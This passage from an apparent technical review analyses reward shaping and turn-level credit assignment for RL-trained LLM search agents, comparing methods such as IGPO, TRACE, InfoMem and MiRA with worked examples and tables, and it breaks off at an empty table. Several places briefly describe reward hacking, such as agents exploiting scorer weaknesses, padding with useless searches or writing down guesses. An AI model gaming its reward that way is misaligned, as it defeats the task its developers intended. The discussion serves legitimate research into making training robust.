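The potentials between the first and last still cancel, but the total now depends on the number of searches. Each extra search that finds nothing adds about −μ/σ. In the film-director example, μ is 0.78 and σ is 1.71, so a useless search lowers the total by about 0.46, which may be welcome because it discourages needless searching. But μ is negative on a question where searches mostly mislead the scorer. With μ = −0.2 and σ = 0.5, a useless search raises the total by 0.4, so the agent is rewarded for delaying its answer.

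Dividing every reward, including the outcome, by the same fixed number would keep the guarantee, because it would only rescale the task. IGPO subtracts a mean from each turn's reward and scales gains and outcomes separately, and both steps change the balance between gains and outcomes.

The reversal therefore happens in IGPO without anyone choosing a large α. Suppose a group consists of the rollout with good evidence and a wrong answer, and the one with three useless searches and a lucky guess. After normalisation, the first turn of the wrong rollout has an advantage of +0.38, and the first turn of the correct rollout has −0.38. Their answer turns have −1 and +1 respectively. IGPO thus encourages the good searches and discourages the wrong answer that followed them. Many designers would want this, but it doesn't satisfy policy invariance.

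*TACO* (2026) describes a similar situation more carefully. The method probes for an answer before and after a tool call and rewards the call by comparing the two outcome scores. The paper proves the usual theorem with a final potential of zero, but notes that GRPO normalises the rewards and that the probe only approximates the value of a state, so it calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise treats reward normalisation, replay buffers (which store old experience) and critics that learn from their own predictions as factors that can determine whether a guarantee holds in practice.

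### Whether exact invariance is worth having

Exact shaping protects the task from a bad scorer. If a teacher gives a useful page a negative reward, or an agent raises its score by writing down a guess, the final correction cancels whatever reward was gained or lost in earlier turns, so the designer does not need to know which errors the scorer makes. This matters most when the scorer is untested or the agent will train long enough to find the scorer's weaknesses.

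Exact shaping also removes partial credit for failed attempts. If two rollouts give wrong answers, one after finding the year and misreading it and the other after finding nothing, both get the same total reward. But a designer may have added turn rewards precisely to tell such rollouts apart.

The final correction can also make early training worse. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the potential was negative except at the end of an episode, and stepping into lava ended the episode. Halfway along the path, a step into lava earned about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step toward the goal earned about +0.12. The theorem held over whole episodes, but a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training and did not speed up learning. A potential based on the shortest open path did speed up learning. A search agent with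 negative potentials has the same incentive to stop early.

Some researchers therefore deliberately give up exact invariance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials nonzero to speed up learning, though this may change the best policy. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice for agents that operate websites in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In their method, MiRA, a learned model predicts how many of a task's subgoals the agent has completed, and each step earns α times the change in this prediction. They write that practical methods of this kind relax the guarantee to make learning easier.

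MiRA fails the check twice, because its shaping reward leaves out the discount and its final potential isn't zero. It computes its returns from the shaped rewards and then subtracts the critic's prediction, so the shaping rewards remain in the advantage. Training the main critic only on true success therefore doesn't guarantee that shaping won't bias the policy away from the task, although the paper suggests it does.

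MiRA still worked well in practice. It raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. The previous best open agent had reached 38.4 per cent. The full system also generated new tasks from the agent's failures, so the shaping reward accounts for only part of the gain.

The choice depends on whether the designer values the final potential for its own sake. For a weak agent that fails most questions, rewarding evidence it didn't use is probably worth some distortion. For a strong agent that gets many questions right, the outcome reward provides plenty of signal, and the scorer's errors become the larger risk. In either case, it is better to include the leftover final potential in the stated objective than to call the reward invariant.

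### Keeping the outcome in charge

A designer who accepts a leftover can limit its size. Let D be the largest possible difference between two final potentials for the same question. If αD is less than 1, no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. In the film-director example, D is 4.7, so the limit on α is again 0.21. Setting a floor under the potential makes D known in advance, but the agent then earns nothing for progress below the floor.

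The same product limits how much accuracy the agent can lose. Let R be a policy's average outcome reward and P its average final potential, with a star for the policy that is best at the original task. If another policy maximises R + αP, then

R + αP ≥ R* + αP*, so R* − R ≤ α · (P − P*) ≤ αD

With α = 0.1 and D = 5, the worst possible loss is 50 percentage points of accuracy, and with α = 0.01 it is 5 points. Actual losses should be much smaller, because better evidence usually leads to better answers. But the calculation shows that ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives much weaker protection than policy invariance.

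A small α also makes the turn rewards small, which may defeat their purpose. A compromise is to give the agent −(α − w)Φ(sₙ) when it answers. Each search still earns α times its gain, but only w times the final potential stays in the objective. Setting w to zero gives exact shaping, and setting it to α removes the correction. The TIPS and IGPO papers do not test any values of w between these two.

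Any weight has to be applied after normalisation, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel it, as it did in Wang's household tasks.

Another safeguard is to phase out the added reward during training, as in policy-invariant explicit shaping, an algorithm described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). This suits an agent that fails nearly every task at first, because it gets partial credit early, when that helps most. By the end, the agent trains only on the task's own reward, but bad behavior learned earlier may persist. *CIGPO* did the opposite and tripled the weight on information gain during training.

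The most direct guard is to pay information gain only when the final answer is correct. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, did this for agents that read a long document in pieces. After each piece of 5,000 tokens, the agent updates a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and it finally answers from the memory alone. The gain is the gold answer's average log-probability with the final memory minus the same figure with an empty one. For each question, the program normalises the gains of the successful rollouts among themselves. The rewards are then

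correct answer: 1 + 0.2 × normalised gain

wrong answer: 0

Correct answers still earn more than incorrect ones in a group of eight, the size that Han and colleagues used. The lowest possible normalised value among eight numbers is −√7 (about −2.6), so a correct answer earns at least 0.47. With more than 26 successful rollouts, however, one extremely low gain could push a correct answer's reward below zero. If only one rollout succeeds, its gain is not normalised, so its reward has no firm lower limit.

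Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 120 updates and compared InfoMem with GRPO using only the outcome reward. InfoMem raised the score from 16.4 to 19.5 on CorpusQA, which requires combining evidence across documents, and from 10.0 to 12.8 on LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations. It also raised the score from 34.7 to 36.8 on a set of synthetic long-document questions. Most of the improvement disappeared without the separate normalisation of the gains, which left the three scores at 16.1, 11.6 and 35.4.

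InfoMem also tested rewarding the gain only on failed rollouts, and on all rollouts. Both versions improved at first and then collapsed. This seems to contradict IGPO, which rewards gains in failed rollouts and did well in its original experiments. A likely reason is that InfoMem gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so rewarding a good memory in a failed rollout also reinforces the wrong answer that followed. IGPO gives the answer turn only the outcome reward. The InfoMem experiments used one small model, 512 training examples and a single gain at the end of each rollout, so they do not show that rewarding gains in failed rollouts must also cause collapse when each turn has its own advantage.

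Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use a gate with firmer limits. A separate model scores the quality of the reasoning, and a formula converts this score to a number q between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 0.8 + 0.2q, so every correct answer gets at least 0.8. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this raised average accuracy on science and mathematics benchmarks by up to 3.9 points.

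Strictly, the gate narrows the set of optimal policies, although the paper includes a theorem that it preserves the set. A policy that is always correct but reasons badly is no longer optimal. This matters little if the agent can always be correct, but a search agent usually can't, and then the gate can reduce accuracy. For example, a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time with q = 0 earns an average reward of 0.72, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time with q = 1 earns 0.80.

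Gating on success also gives up partial credit entirely, so a group in which every rollout fails still teaches the policy nothing.

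## Why early correct steps earn too little

Without a gate on success, information gain rewards progress in failed rollouts, but it gives very little to a bridge step, such as the 0.1 for finding the director in the film-director example. Part of the shortfall comes from what the potential measures and on what scale. Discounting and normalisation can increase the shortfall when the trainer turns gains into advantages. Correcting one of these causes can leave the others in place.

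### Answering now and finding out later

The potential measures how likely the scorer is to give the gold answer if it has to answer immediately, but a designer usually cares about the chance that the agent will get the answer right by the end of the rollout. A search that reveals the answer raises both. A bridge step raises the chance of eventual success but hardly changes the chance of answering correctly now.

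Suppose again that the agent in the example eventually succeeds 50 per cent of the time from the question alone, 80 per cent once it knows the director and 100 per cent once it has found the year. The table compares how much each turn adds to the logarithms of the two probabilities.

| Turn | Answering now | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.0 | 0.00 |
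| 3 (finds the year) | 4.6 | 0.22 |

Finding the director accounts for 2 per cent of the total in the first column and 68 per cent in the second.

The two are easy to confuse. Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives IGPO's reward as the change in log P(success | history), where a learned verifier or the language model itself estimates the probability. That is the quantity in the right-hand column, but IGPO computes the one in the left-hand column. A reader who relied on the survey would expect IGPO to give a bridge step a good reward.

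*TreeHCA* describes the gold answer's likelihood more carefully, as a "computable surrogate" for the success probabilities in its theory. The substitution works well for a search that finds the answer but badly for a bridge step. This is also a practical drawback in *TreeHCA*, because the program collects alternatives to a turn when its gain is negative. A sensible first search with a negative gain, like the −0.39 for looking up Augusta Marie, could therefore trigger extra sampling that would be more useful elsewhere.

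How a designer divides up the tools can also create bridge steps. The agents Tao and colleagues train have separate tools for searching and opening a page. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer's likelihood then jumps when the agent opens one. If the search tool returned whole pages, the same query would earn the gain at once.

### A documented case

*Harness-G* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a rollout with almost the same structure as the film-director example. The agent chooses actions from a menu instead of writing queries. It can keep a sentence as evidence, look up a person or thing, or answer. The question is when the director of *The Metamorphosis of Mr. Samsa* was born. The agent keeps a sentence that names Caroline Leaf as the director, then looks her up and finds the date, 12 August 1946.

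The scorer, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives the first action a probability gain of about 0 and looking up Leaf a gain of 0.61. Looking up Franz Kafka or the film's title at that point would have gained almost nothing. Most of the credit among the lookups therefore goes to the right one, but the first action, which made Leaf available to look up, gets almost none.

Hou and colleagues write that gains measured step by step "systematically undervalue" early steps of this kind. Their example is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the scorer's input includes every sentence that has appeared on the menu, whether or not the agent has kept it. The sentence about Leaf was already on the opening menu, so keeping it could not change the score, and the zero is partly due to the setup. A search that brought up her name for the first time might have earned some reward. The example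 is also a single rollout, chosen to illustrate the method.

### A model with four facts

An invented model makes it possible to calculate when early facts earn too little. Suppose a question needs four facts, which the agent finds one at a time. The scorer guesses each missing fact with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others. Once the agent has found k facts, the probability of answering correctly straight away is

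P(k) = 0.05⁴⁻ᵏ

Each new fact makes the answer 20 times as likely, so a log-probability reward gives every fact the same credit, about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). At least in this idealised case, a reward can measure the chance of answering correctly now without disadvantaging early steps.

Now suppose the scorer can also name the answer 1 per cent of the time without using the chain of facts at all. If the answer is a birth year and about a hundred years are plausible, a blind guess would do roughly that well. The probability becomes

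P(k) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05⁴⁻ᵏ

| Facts found | P(k), chain only | Gain | P(k), with the 1% guess | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | | 1.0006% | | |
| 1 | 0.0125% | 3.0 | 1.012% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.0 | 1.25% | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 3.0 | 5.95% | 1.56 | 33.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 3.0 | 100% | 2.82 | 61.3% |

The first fact still makes the chain 20 times as likely to succeed, but this raises the chance from only 0.0006 to 0.0125 per cent, far below the 1 per cent chance of guessing the answer. A fact earns a substantial reward only once the chain is more likely than a guess to produce the answer.

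The shares therefore depend a good deal on the type of answer. For a yes-or-no question, a blind guess is right half the time, and the first three facts together earn only 7 per cent of the total. If the answer is an obscure name that a blind guess would get right only once in 10,000 attempts, the four facts earn 8, 27, 32 and 33 per cent, so the first still earns much less than the others.

By contrast, if the agent finds each remaining fact 80 per cent of the time, its chance of eventual success (finding all four) rises from 41 per cent at the start to 51, 64, 80 and finally 100 per cent. Each fact adds 0.22 to the natural log of that chance. A potential based on this log would therefore reward all four facts equally, regardless of what the scorer could predict.

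### Combining facts without writing out the reasoning

The model assumes that the scorer can combine all the facts in the transcript. In practice, the scorer has to do this without writing any reasoning, because the gold answer comes straight after the stub sentence. If it can't, even a transcript with every fact needed for the answer may get a low score.

Language models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes models that could name a person's closest friend and give that friend's birth date, but failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend. They failed even when they answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly. Training on text that combined facts helped with new questions about the people in that text, but never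 with questions about people who had not appeared in such text. A scorer may therefore have the same problem when the text it scores is about unfamiliar people.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on as many as 1 trillion tokens. In one task, the models had to give a birth year that they could work out only through another person. Most did little better than guessing, although they scored at least 99 per cent on the single-step version. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 per cent, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The paper adds that larger models with more training data may do better.

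Some studies have looked inside models for an explanation. According to the summary in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the linking person or thing correctly, but its higher layers then fail to use it. This internal failure is similar to the case where the transcript contains a bridge step but the score does not reflect it.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It tested Gemma-2-27B on puzzles in which each example paired a starting item with a target but left out the link between them. The model reached high accuracy with 20 examples, and its internal activity suggested that it worked out the missing link, but a scorer in training gets no such examples.

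None of these experiments scored a search transcript, so the size of the effect in training is unknown. A transcript makes the task easier because it contains the director's name, but also harder because the name may appear among thousands of tokens of search results.

Turn boundaries can also misplace the gain, because IGPO computes the score at the end of the tool response, before the agent has reasoned about what it found. Suppose the agent must decide which of two films has the younger director and has just found both birth dates. The scorer might give the right film a probability of 50 per cent before the search, 55 per cent after it, and 95 per cent once the agent has written out the comparison.

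The search then earns only 0.10, while the written comparison is worth 0.55. If the agent searches again, the comparison is part of that next turn, which earns the 0.55 even if its search is useless. If the agent answers instead, no turn earns the 0.55, because the answer turn receives only the outcome reward.

### How the scale changes the shares

For small changes, the gain in probability is roughly the gain in log-probability multiplied by the current probability. That probability is usually low early in a search, so measuring gains in probability instead of log-probability shrinks early rewards further. This is why the bridge step's share in the film-director example is 2.1 per cent in log-probability but only 0.1 per cent in probability.

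In the four-fact model, rewarding gains in probability gives the facts 0.01, 0.2, 4.8 and 95 per cent of the total reward, with or without the blind guess. Rewarding gains in log-probability can give them equal shares, but only if guessing adds nothing. The first version of IGPO, Chen and colleagues' A²TGPO and *Harness-G* all measure gains in probability, so some of the low rewards for early steps in those methods come from the choice of scale alone.

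Tao and colleagues use a third scale, which favours late steps more than log-probability does. They measure the gap between the gold answer's average log-probability and zero, its value when the model is certain of that answer. Each turn's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the old gap to the new one. They reason that narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half of what remains, whereas narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 hardly matters.

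In the example, the bridge step reduces the gap from 5.0 to 4.9 and earns log(5.0/4.9) = 0.02. Finding the year reduces it from 4.9 to 0.3 and earns 2.79. The bridge step's share of the total reward is now 0.7 per cent. These figures leave out a small constant that the method adds to each gap. In the four-fact model without guessing, the first three facts earn 0.29, 0.41 and 0.69 instead of 3.0 each.

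This scale is a reasonable measure of how close the question is to being settled. Using it to reward early steps makes the under-rewarding worse, because an essential search can produce only a small change when the agent is still far from the answer. Tao and colleagues recognise that a tool's effect may come late, and their method passes some later gains back to earlier turns.

Log-probability has its own drawback, because a scale that makes early facts more visible also makes the scorer's early errors more visible.

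### Gains that arrive later

The return-to-go gives the bridge step credit for the later 4.6. The step would not get this credit if each turn received only its own gain, as in *CIGPO*. A discount weakens the credit, as the table shows for the three searches in the example.

| Turn | Own gain only | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.95 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.25 | 3.83 |
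| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.0 | 4.6 | 4.37 | 4.14 |
| 3 (finds the year) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

The bridge step has the highest return when γ = 1 but the lowest when γ = 0.95, where the repeated search earns more only because it is one turn closer to the year. For these gains, the bridge step has a higher return than the repeated search only if γ is above about 0.98.

The choice of discount matters more in longer rollouts. A gain that arrives 20 turns later keeps 36 per cent of its value with γ = 0.95 and 12 per cent with γ = 0.9. After 50 turns, γ = 0.95 leaves less than 8 per cent. Some designers want a discount because it discourages needless searches, but it reduces the credit for an early step by the same amount whether or not the turns in between were necessary.

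Setting λ below 1 in PPO can have a similar effect, because the bridge step's credit then depends more on whether the critic has learned that knowing the director makes a later gain likely.

### What subtracting the mean does

Wang and colleagues set γ to 1 in IGPO, yet the method gives the bridge step a lower advantage than the repeated search. This happens because IGPO subtracts the group's mean gain from each turn's gain before adding up the turns.

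Let T be the number of the answer turn, and let μ and σ again be the mean and standard deviation of the group's gains. From turn t onward there are T − t searches, and each has lost μ. The normalised return is therefore

Gₜ = [sum of the gains from turn t onward − (T − t) · μ] / σ

The subtraction is largest for the first turn and falls by μ with every turn after that. In the film-director example and its failed partner, μ is 0.78, σ is 1.71 and T is 4. For the successful rollout, this gives:

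| Turn | Sum of gains from here | (T − t) · μ | Normalised return | Return if only divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 4.7 | 2.35 | 1.38 | 2.75 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 4.6 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 2.69 |
| 3 (finds the year) | 4.6 | 0.78 | 2.24 | 2.69 |

The outcome reward adds another 1 to each turn, which doesn't change the order. Dividing by σ doesn't either, as the last column shows. The reversal comes entirely from subtracting μ once for every remaining search. Subtracting the same number from each complete return would have left the bridge step ahead.

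The returns of two neighbouring turns differ by (rₜ − μ)/σ, so a turn ranks above the next one only if its gain is above the group's mean. A bridge step's gain will usually be below the mean when some rollout in the group finds the answer, because the large gain from finding it raises the mean. When μ is negative, subtracting it increases every turn's reward, which favours early turns.

Training also compares steps across rollouts. The bridge step has a normalised return of +1.38, while the first search in the failed partner rollout has −1.38, so the update still favours finding the director over finding nothing.

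The problem can be worse when rollouts differ in length. Suppose two rollouts of the same question both gain 4.7 and answer correctly, one in three searches and the other in six. The mean gain per turn is 9.4/9, or 1.04. Before division by σ, the first turn's return is 4.7 − 3.13 = +1.57 in the short rollout and 4.7 − 6.27 = −1.57 in the long one. The outcome rewards are equal, so they contribute nothing. Training therefore discourages the first step of the longer rollout, even if that step was sound and the wasted searches came later.

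A related length effect can occur with outcome rewards alone. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses methods that compute the mean and standard deviation over turns, so that rollouts with more turns count more heavily. If wrong rollouts have Δ times as many turns as correct ones on average, this multiplies the advantage of correct rollouts by √Δ and that of wrong ones by 1/√Δ. When correct rollouts take four times as many turns as wrong ones, Δ is 1/4, which halves the positive advantage of correct rollouts and doubles the negative advantage of wrong ones. The later version of IGPO avoids this problem because it normalises outcome rewards once per rollout.

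### The dispute over pooling turns

Chen and colleagues object to pooling the gains from all turns. They compared rollouts for the same question and found an average similarity of 0.62 at the same turn and 0.38 between different turns. Same-turn similarity fell from 0.86 at turn 1 to 0.42 at turn 5. They argue for comparing first searches with other first searches, since later ones start from different evidence.

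*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), which assigns credit without a verifier, argues instead for pooling positions when normalising rewards. Normalising each position separately gives every position the same spread of rewards, while pooling lets consistently larger rewards stay larger. This helps when a large reward means an important turn, but it leaves bridge steps under-rewarded.

A²TGPO's ablation offers some evidence against pooling. With Qwen3-4B, replacing IGPO's pooled normalisation with separate normalisation at each position raised average exact match on the multi-hop sets by 1.4 points to 46.27 per cent, slightly above GRPO. The gain fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, but it is small, and the comparison does not isolate bridge steps.

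Chen and colleagues also point out that the return for an early turn sums more terms. If the normalised gains were independent, the variance of that sum would grow in proportion to the number of turns. With nine searches, the first turn's return would then have three times the standard deviation of the last one's. An early step can therefore receive a large positive or negative advantage mostly because of what happened after it. This random variation is a separate problem from low average reward, and a bridge step can suffer from both.

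### When the agent never finds the answer

Passing later gains back to a bridge step increases its reward only if a later turn has a positive gain. Suppose an agent fails in two rollouts, but in one it finds the director before getting stuck. The gains in that rollout are 0.1, 0 and 0, and the gains in the other are all zero. The outcome rewards are equal, so only the 0.1 distinguishes the two.

IGPO's normalisation helps here because it divides by a standard deviation of only 0.037, which enlarges the small gain. The first turns receive advantages of +1.34 and −1.34, so training encourages the search that found the director.

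This result is fragile, however. If the scorer mistakenly raises the potential by 0.2 after a useless second search in the other rollout, the advantages of the two first turns become −0.65 and +0.65. Training then discourages finding the director, because this small scoring error outweighs the gain of 0.1.

The signal nearly vanishes when the successful rollout joins the original two. Its gain of 4.6 raises the standard deviation to 1.44. With the outcome reward included, the first turn of the stuck rollout, which found the director and then failed, now receives −1.75. The first turn of the rollout that found nothing receives −1.82, just 0.07 less.

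The successful rollout also found the director in its first turn and receives +3.57 for it. On average, the group's rewards still encourage that search, but almost entirely because one agent went on to find the year. Information gain therefore gives failed attempts much less partial credit for a bridge step than its designers intend.

### When the bias disappears

If the trainer adds up the gains without discounting or normalising them, the three searches in the successful rollout have returns of 4.7, 4.6 and 4.6. The bridge step's small immediate gain does not put it at a disadvantage, because its return also includes the full value of the later discovery.

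The repeated search still earns almost as much in this rollout, but the averages over many rollouts differ. Suppose the agent finds the year 80 per cent of the time after learning the director's name and 50 per cent of the time after a useless first search, and gains nothing more when it fails. The average return is 0.1 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 3.78 for the bridge step and 0.5 × 4.7 = 2.35 for the useless search. With only a few rollouts per question, chance can easily hide this difference.

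Many early searches are not bridge steps and already earn enough reward. In Chen and colleagues' training runs on multi-hop questions, the first search tended to earn the largest gain, which they attribute to its being compared with having no search results at all. A successful first search also leaves less for later turns to gain, so pooled normalisation can make a useful later search look poor.

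A bridge step can also earn a large gain if the scorer has already learned the next fact and can connect it to the one the step found. Once the director's name appears in the transcript, the scorer may give the correct birth year a high probability before the agent looks it up. The bridge step then receives most of the reward, and the search that finds the year in a document receives little.

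## Sharing later gains among the turns that led to them

The trainer can reward a bridge step more, without changing the potential, by giving it part of a later turn's gain. The return-to-go already does this, but it credits every earlier turn, so in the film-director example the repeated search gets 4.6, almost as much as the bridge step's 4.7. Some newer methods share a gain only among the few turns just before it. Others record what each turn found and credit the turns whose findings the agent used later.

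### TRACE's log-ratio reward and look-ahead

TRACE, Tao and colleagues' method, adds turn rewards to GRPO. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the gold answer's average log-probability ℓₖ after tool call k. The remaining gap is

dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε

where ε is a small offset, 0.1 in training. The value of the transcript is log(d₀/dₖ), which starts at zero, and a turn's reward is the change in this value:

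δₖ = log(dₖ₋₁/dₖ)

A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. The offset stops the reward from growing without limit when the answer is almost certain. A rise in log-probability from −0.01 to −0.001 would earn 2.3 without the offset but earns 0.09 with it.

With the offset included, the three searches in the film-director example receive rewards of 0.02, 0 and 2.53, so the bridge step gets 0.8 per cent of the total.

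The look-ahead then gives each turn a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next few turns. With a window of K turns and a discount γ, the credit is

cₖ = (δₖ + γ·δₖ₊₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹·δₖ₊ᴷ₋₁) / (1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹)

and the window stops early if the agent makes no more tool calls. Tao and colleagues use K = 3 and γ = 0.8. For the example, this gives

bridge step: (0.02 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 2.53) / 2.44 = 0.67

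repeated search: (0 + 0.8 × 2.53) / 1.8 = 1.12

search that finds the year: 2.53

The bridge step now gets a useful amount of credit, but the repeated search gets more. The discount favours the repeated search because it came one turn closer to the discovery, and the division favours it because its window contains fewer turns. Without the division, the credits would be 1.64 and 2.02. Without either the division or the discount, they would be 2.55 and 2.53, which is the return-to-go again.

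TRACE also adds an outcome term to the credit of turns whose window reaches the last tool call. The term is 2 × γᵐ × the rollout's GRPO advantage, where m is the number of turns until the answer. Each token in a tool turn then gets the GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times the turn's total credit. With a GRPO advantage of +1, tokens in the three searches get 1.34, 1.48 and 1.83. Most of each value comes from the outcome, so ranking the repeated search above the bridge step does limited harm here.

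The short window is a bigger problem when the discovery comes later. Suppose the agent makes two useless searches after finding the director, and finds the year in turn 4. The window for turn 1 ends at turn 3, so the bridge step earns only 0.01 from the gains, while the useless searches earn 0.66 and 1.12. Tao and colleagues allowed up to 60 tool calls per rollout, which is more than enough for such delays.

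Some of the rollouts they print show the same weakness. In one, the agent had to name the manager of a suicide-prevention programme for the rail industry. Its four tool calls had one-step credits of 1.63, −1.03, −1.04 and 6.05. The second and third opened plausible pages that did not contain the answer, and the fourth opened the page that did. Applying the look-ahead to these figures gives 0.06, 0.82, 2.11 and 6.05. The first call loses nearly all its credit, and the second and third now earn a positive reward.

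The look-ahead also spreads later mistakes backward. In a failed rollout, the third tool call gained 1.49, after which the scorer strongly favoured the right answer. Two calls later, the agent searched a page for a phrase from one of its own queries and took the match as evidence for a wrong answer, and that call lost 4.83. The look-ahead lowers the third call's credit from 1.49 to −0.66. Outcome-only training also penalises good turns for later mistakes, and turn rewards are supposed to correct that.

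### The argument for paying more near the answer

Tao and colleagues chose the log-ratio because they think a turn that brings the scorer close to the answer should earn more than one that leaves the scorer far from it. They compare two turns from real rollouts. One raised the average log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57 and the other from −10.66 to −7.11. Both gains are about 3.55, but the log-ratio rewards are 1.18 and 0.41.

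When used to assign credit, the log-ratio scale shifts reward toward the end of a search, which makes the under-rewarding of bridge steps worse. Tao and colleagues therefore need the look-ahead to move some of that reward back to earlier turns.

They also tested the scale on 830 finished rollouts with 3,742 tool calls. The sum of each rollout's turn rewards had a correlation with the outcome of 0.71 for the log-ratio and 0.60 for plain differences in log-probability. Among pairs of rollouts with similar starting scores, the log-ratio total ranked 98.2 per cent in the same order as the final log-probability, and the plain total ranked 97.3 per cent in that order.

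This test provides little evidence about credit for individual turns. On both scales, the total depends only on the first and last scores, so it would be the same if the entire gain went to a useless turn in the middle. The results show only that the log-ratio is a good summary of a whole rollout.

### How well TRACE worked

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on synthetic questions that require evidence from at least two documents. They compared three turn rewards on BrowseComp-Plus. The "remaining gap" version divides each gain in log-probability by the gap before the turn.

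| Training method | Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 30.0% |
| With plain differences in log-probability | 32.4% |
| With remaining gap | 34.6% |
| With log-ratio | 35.5% |

The log-ratio did best, although it gives a bridge step a smaller share of the total than plain differences or the remaining gap, which both give that step about 2.1 per cent in the film-director example. This is some evidence that giving early steps a larger share does not always improve training.

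However, each setting had only one run, and Tao and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences. The plain version may also have done worse partly because its rewards were too large, if both versions had the same weight in training. TRACE does not normalise its turn rewards, and plain differences are larger, totalling 4.7 in the example compared with 2.5 for the log-ratio.

In a separate experiment on that weight, accuracy rose from 33.6 to 35.6 per cent as the weight went from 1 to 3, then fell to 34.5 and 31.1 per cent at higher weights. The training settings list a value of 0.2, which does not match these weights, so anyone reproducing the method should check which scale the code uses.

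The length of the look-ahead also had a large effect. Accuracy was 30.0 per cent without gain-based turn rewards, 34.7 and 35.6 at moderate look-ahead lengths, and 28.9 at the longest. The improvement over 30.0 does not isolate the effect of the look-ahead, because adding the gains could also have raised accuracy. The poor result at the longest setting is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Tao and colleagues suggest that loosely related later turns add noise, but a longer window also lets more turns receive part of the outcome reward.

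TRACE also outperformed GRPO on average across BrowseComp-Plus and three live-web benchmarks. Replacing GRPO with TRACE raised average accuracy from 29.5 to 34.0 per cent for the 4B model and from 32.5 to 38.1 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both methods used the same training questions and tools, which makes this one of the better comparisons of turn rewards in long searches. The results support the combination of rewards but do not show that the credit reached the right early turns.

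### Rewarding progress from a low starting point

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues for the opposite preference. It trains models to solve mathematics problems and treats progress as more valuable when the model is still confused than when it has almost finished.

Their method cuts a written solution into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each cut, it has the model answer several times with at most 16 more tokens. The share of correct answers is the potential, so like the probability of the gold answer, it measures the chance of answering correctly now. A segment earns

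γ·Φ(after) − Φ(before) = γ·gain − (1 − γ)·Φ(before)

where γ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Ai and colleagues call the last term a "reasoning tax". It is larger when the potential is already high, so a late gain has to be bigger to earn the same reward.

For a long segment with γ = 0.9, a rise from 0 to 0.3 receives a reward of 0.27, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 receives 0.21. For a very short segment, γ is close to 1 and both rises receive about 0.3. Discounting reduces the reward by at most 0.1, so it only mildly favors early progress.

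This method does little for a bridge step, because the step's gain is so small that even a low penalty leaves almost no reward. A designer also can't apply the same formula to log-probabilities, because they make the potential negative, which turns the penalty into a reward for idle turns.

With three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, SHAPE raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.6 to 3.8 points over GRPO and shortened solutions by 23 to 32 per cent. The method also penalises length and gives extra credit to uncertain tokens, so it is unclear how much its preference for early progress contributed to these results. Tao and colleagues did not include a scale that favours low starting points in their comparison of reward scales, so it is not known whether such a preference would help a search agent.

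### Following what each turn supplied

TRACE shares a gain among turns according to how recent each turn is. Hou and colleagues' *Harness-G* shares it according to whether a later turn used something the earlier turn supplied. Each sentence or entity on its menu has an identifier. When turn u acts on an item that turn t produced, the program records a link from t to u.

After the rollout, the program works backward along these links. Let pᵤ be turn u's own gain, and let Eᵤ be the credit that u receives from later turns. The program computes

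Rᵤ = pᵤ + γ·Eᵤ

and divides Rᵤ equally among the turns that directly supplied u. The sum of the shares that turn t receives is Eₜ. Hou and colleagues set γ to 1, so a gain does not shrink as it passes along a chain of links.

In the film-director example, turn 3 searches for the director whose name turn 1 found, so the program would link turn 1 to turn 3 and pass back the whole gain of 4.6. The repeated search receives nothing because no later turn uses anything new from it. The table compares this method with TRACE. It uses gains in log-probability and adds each turn's own gain to the credit that turn receives through the links. The columns have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

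| Turn | Own gain | TRACE without look-ahead | TRACE with look-ahead | Credit through links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
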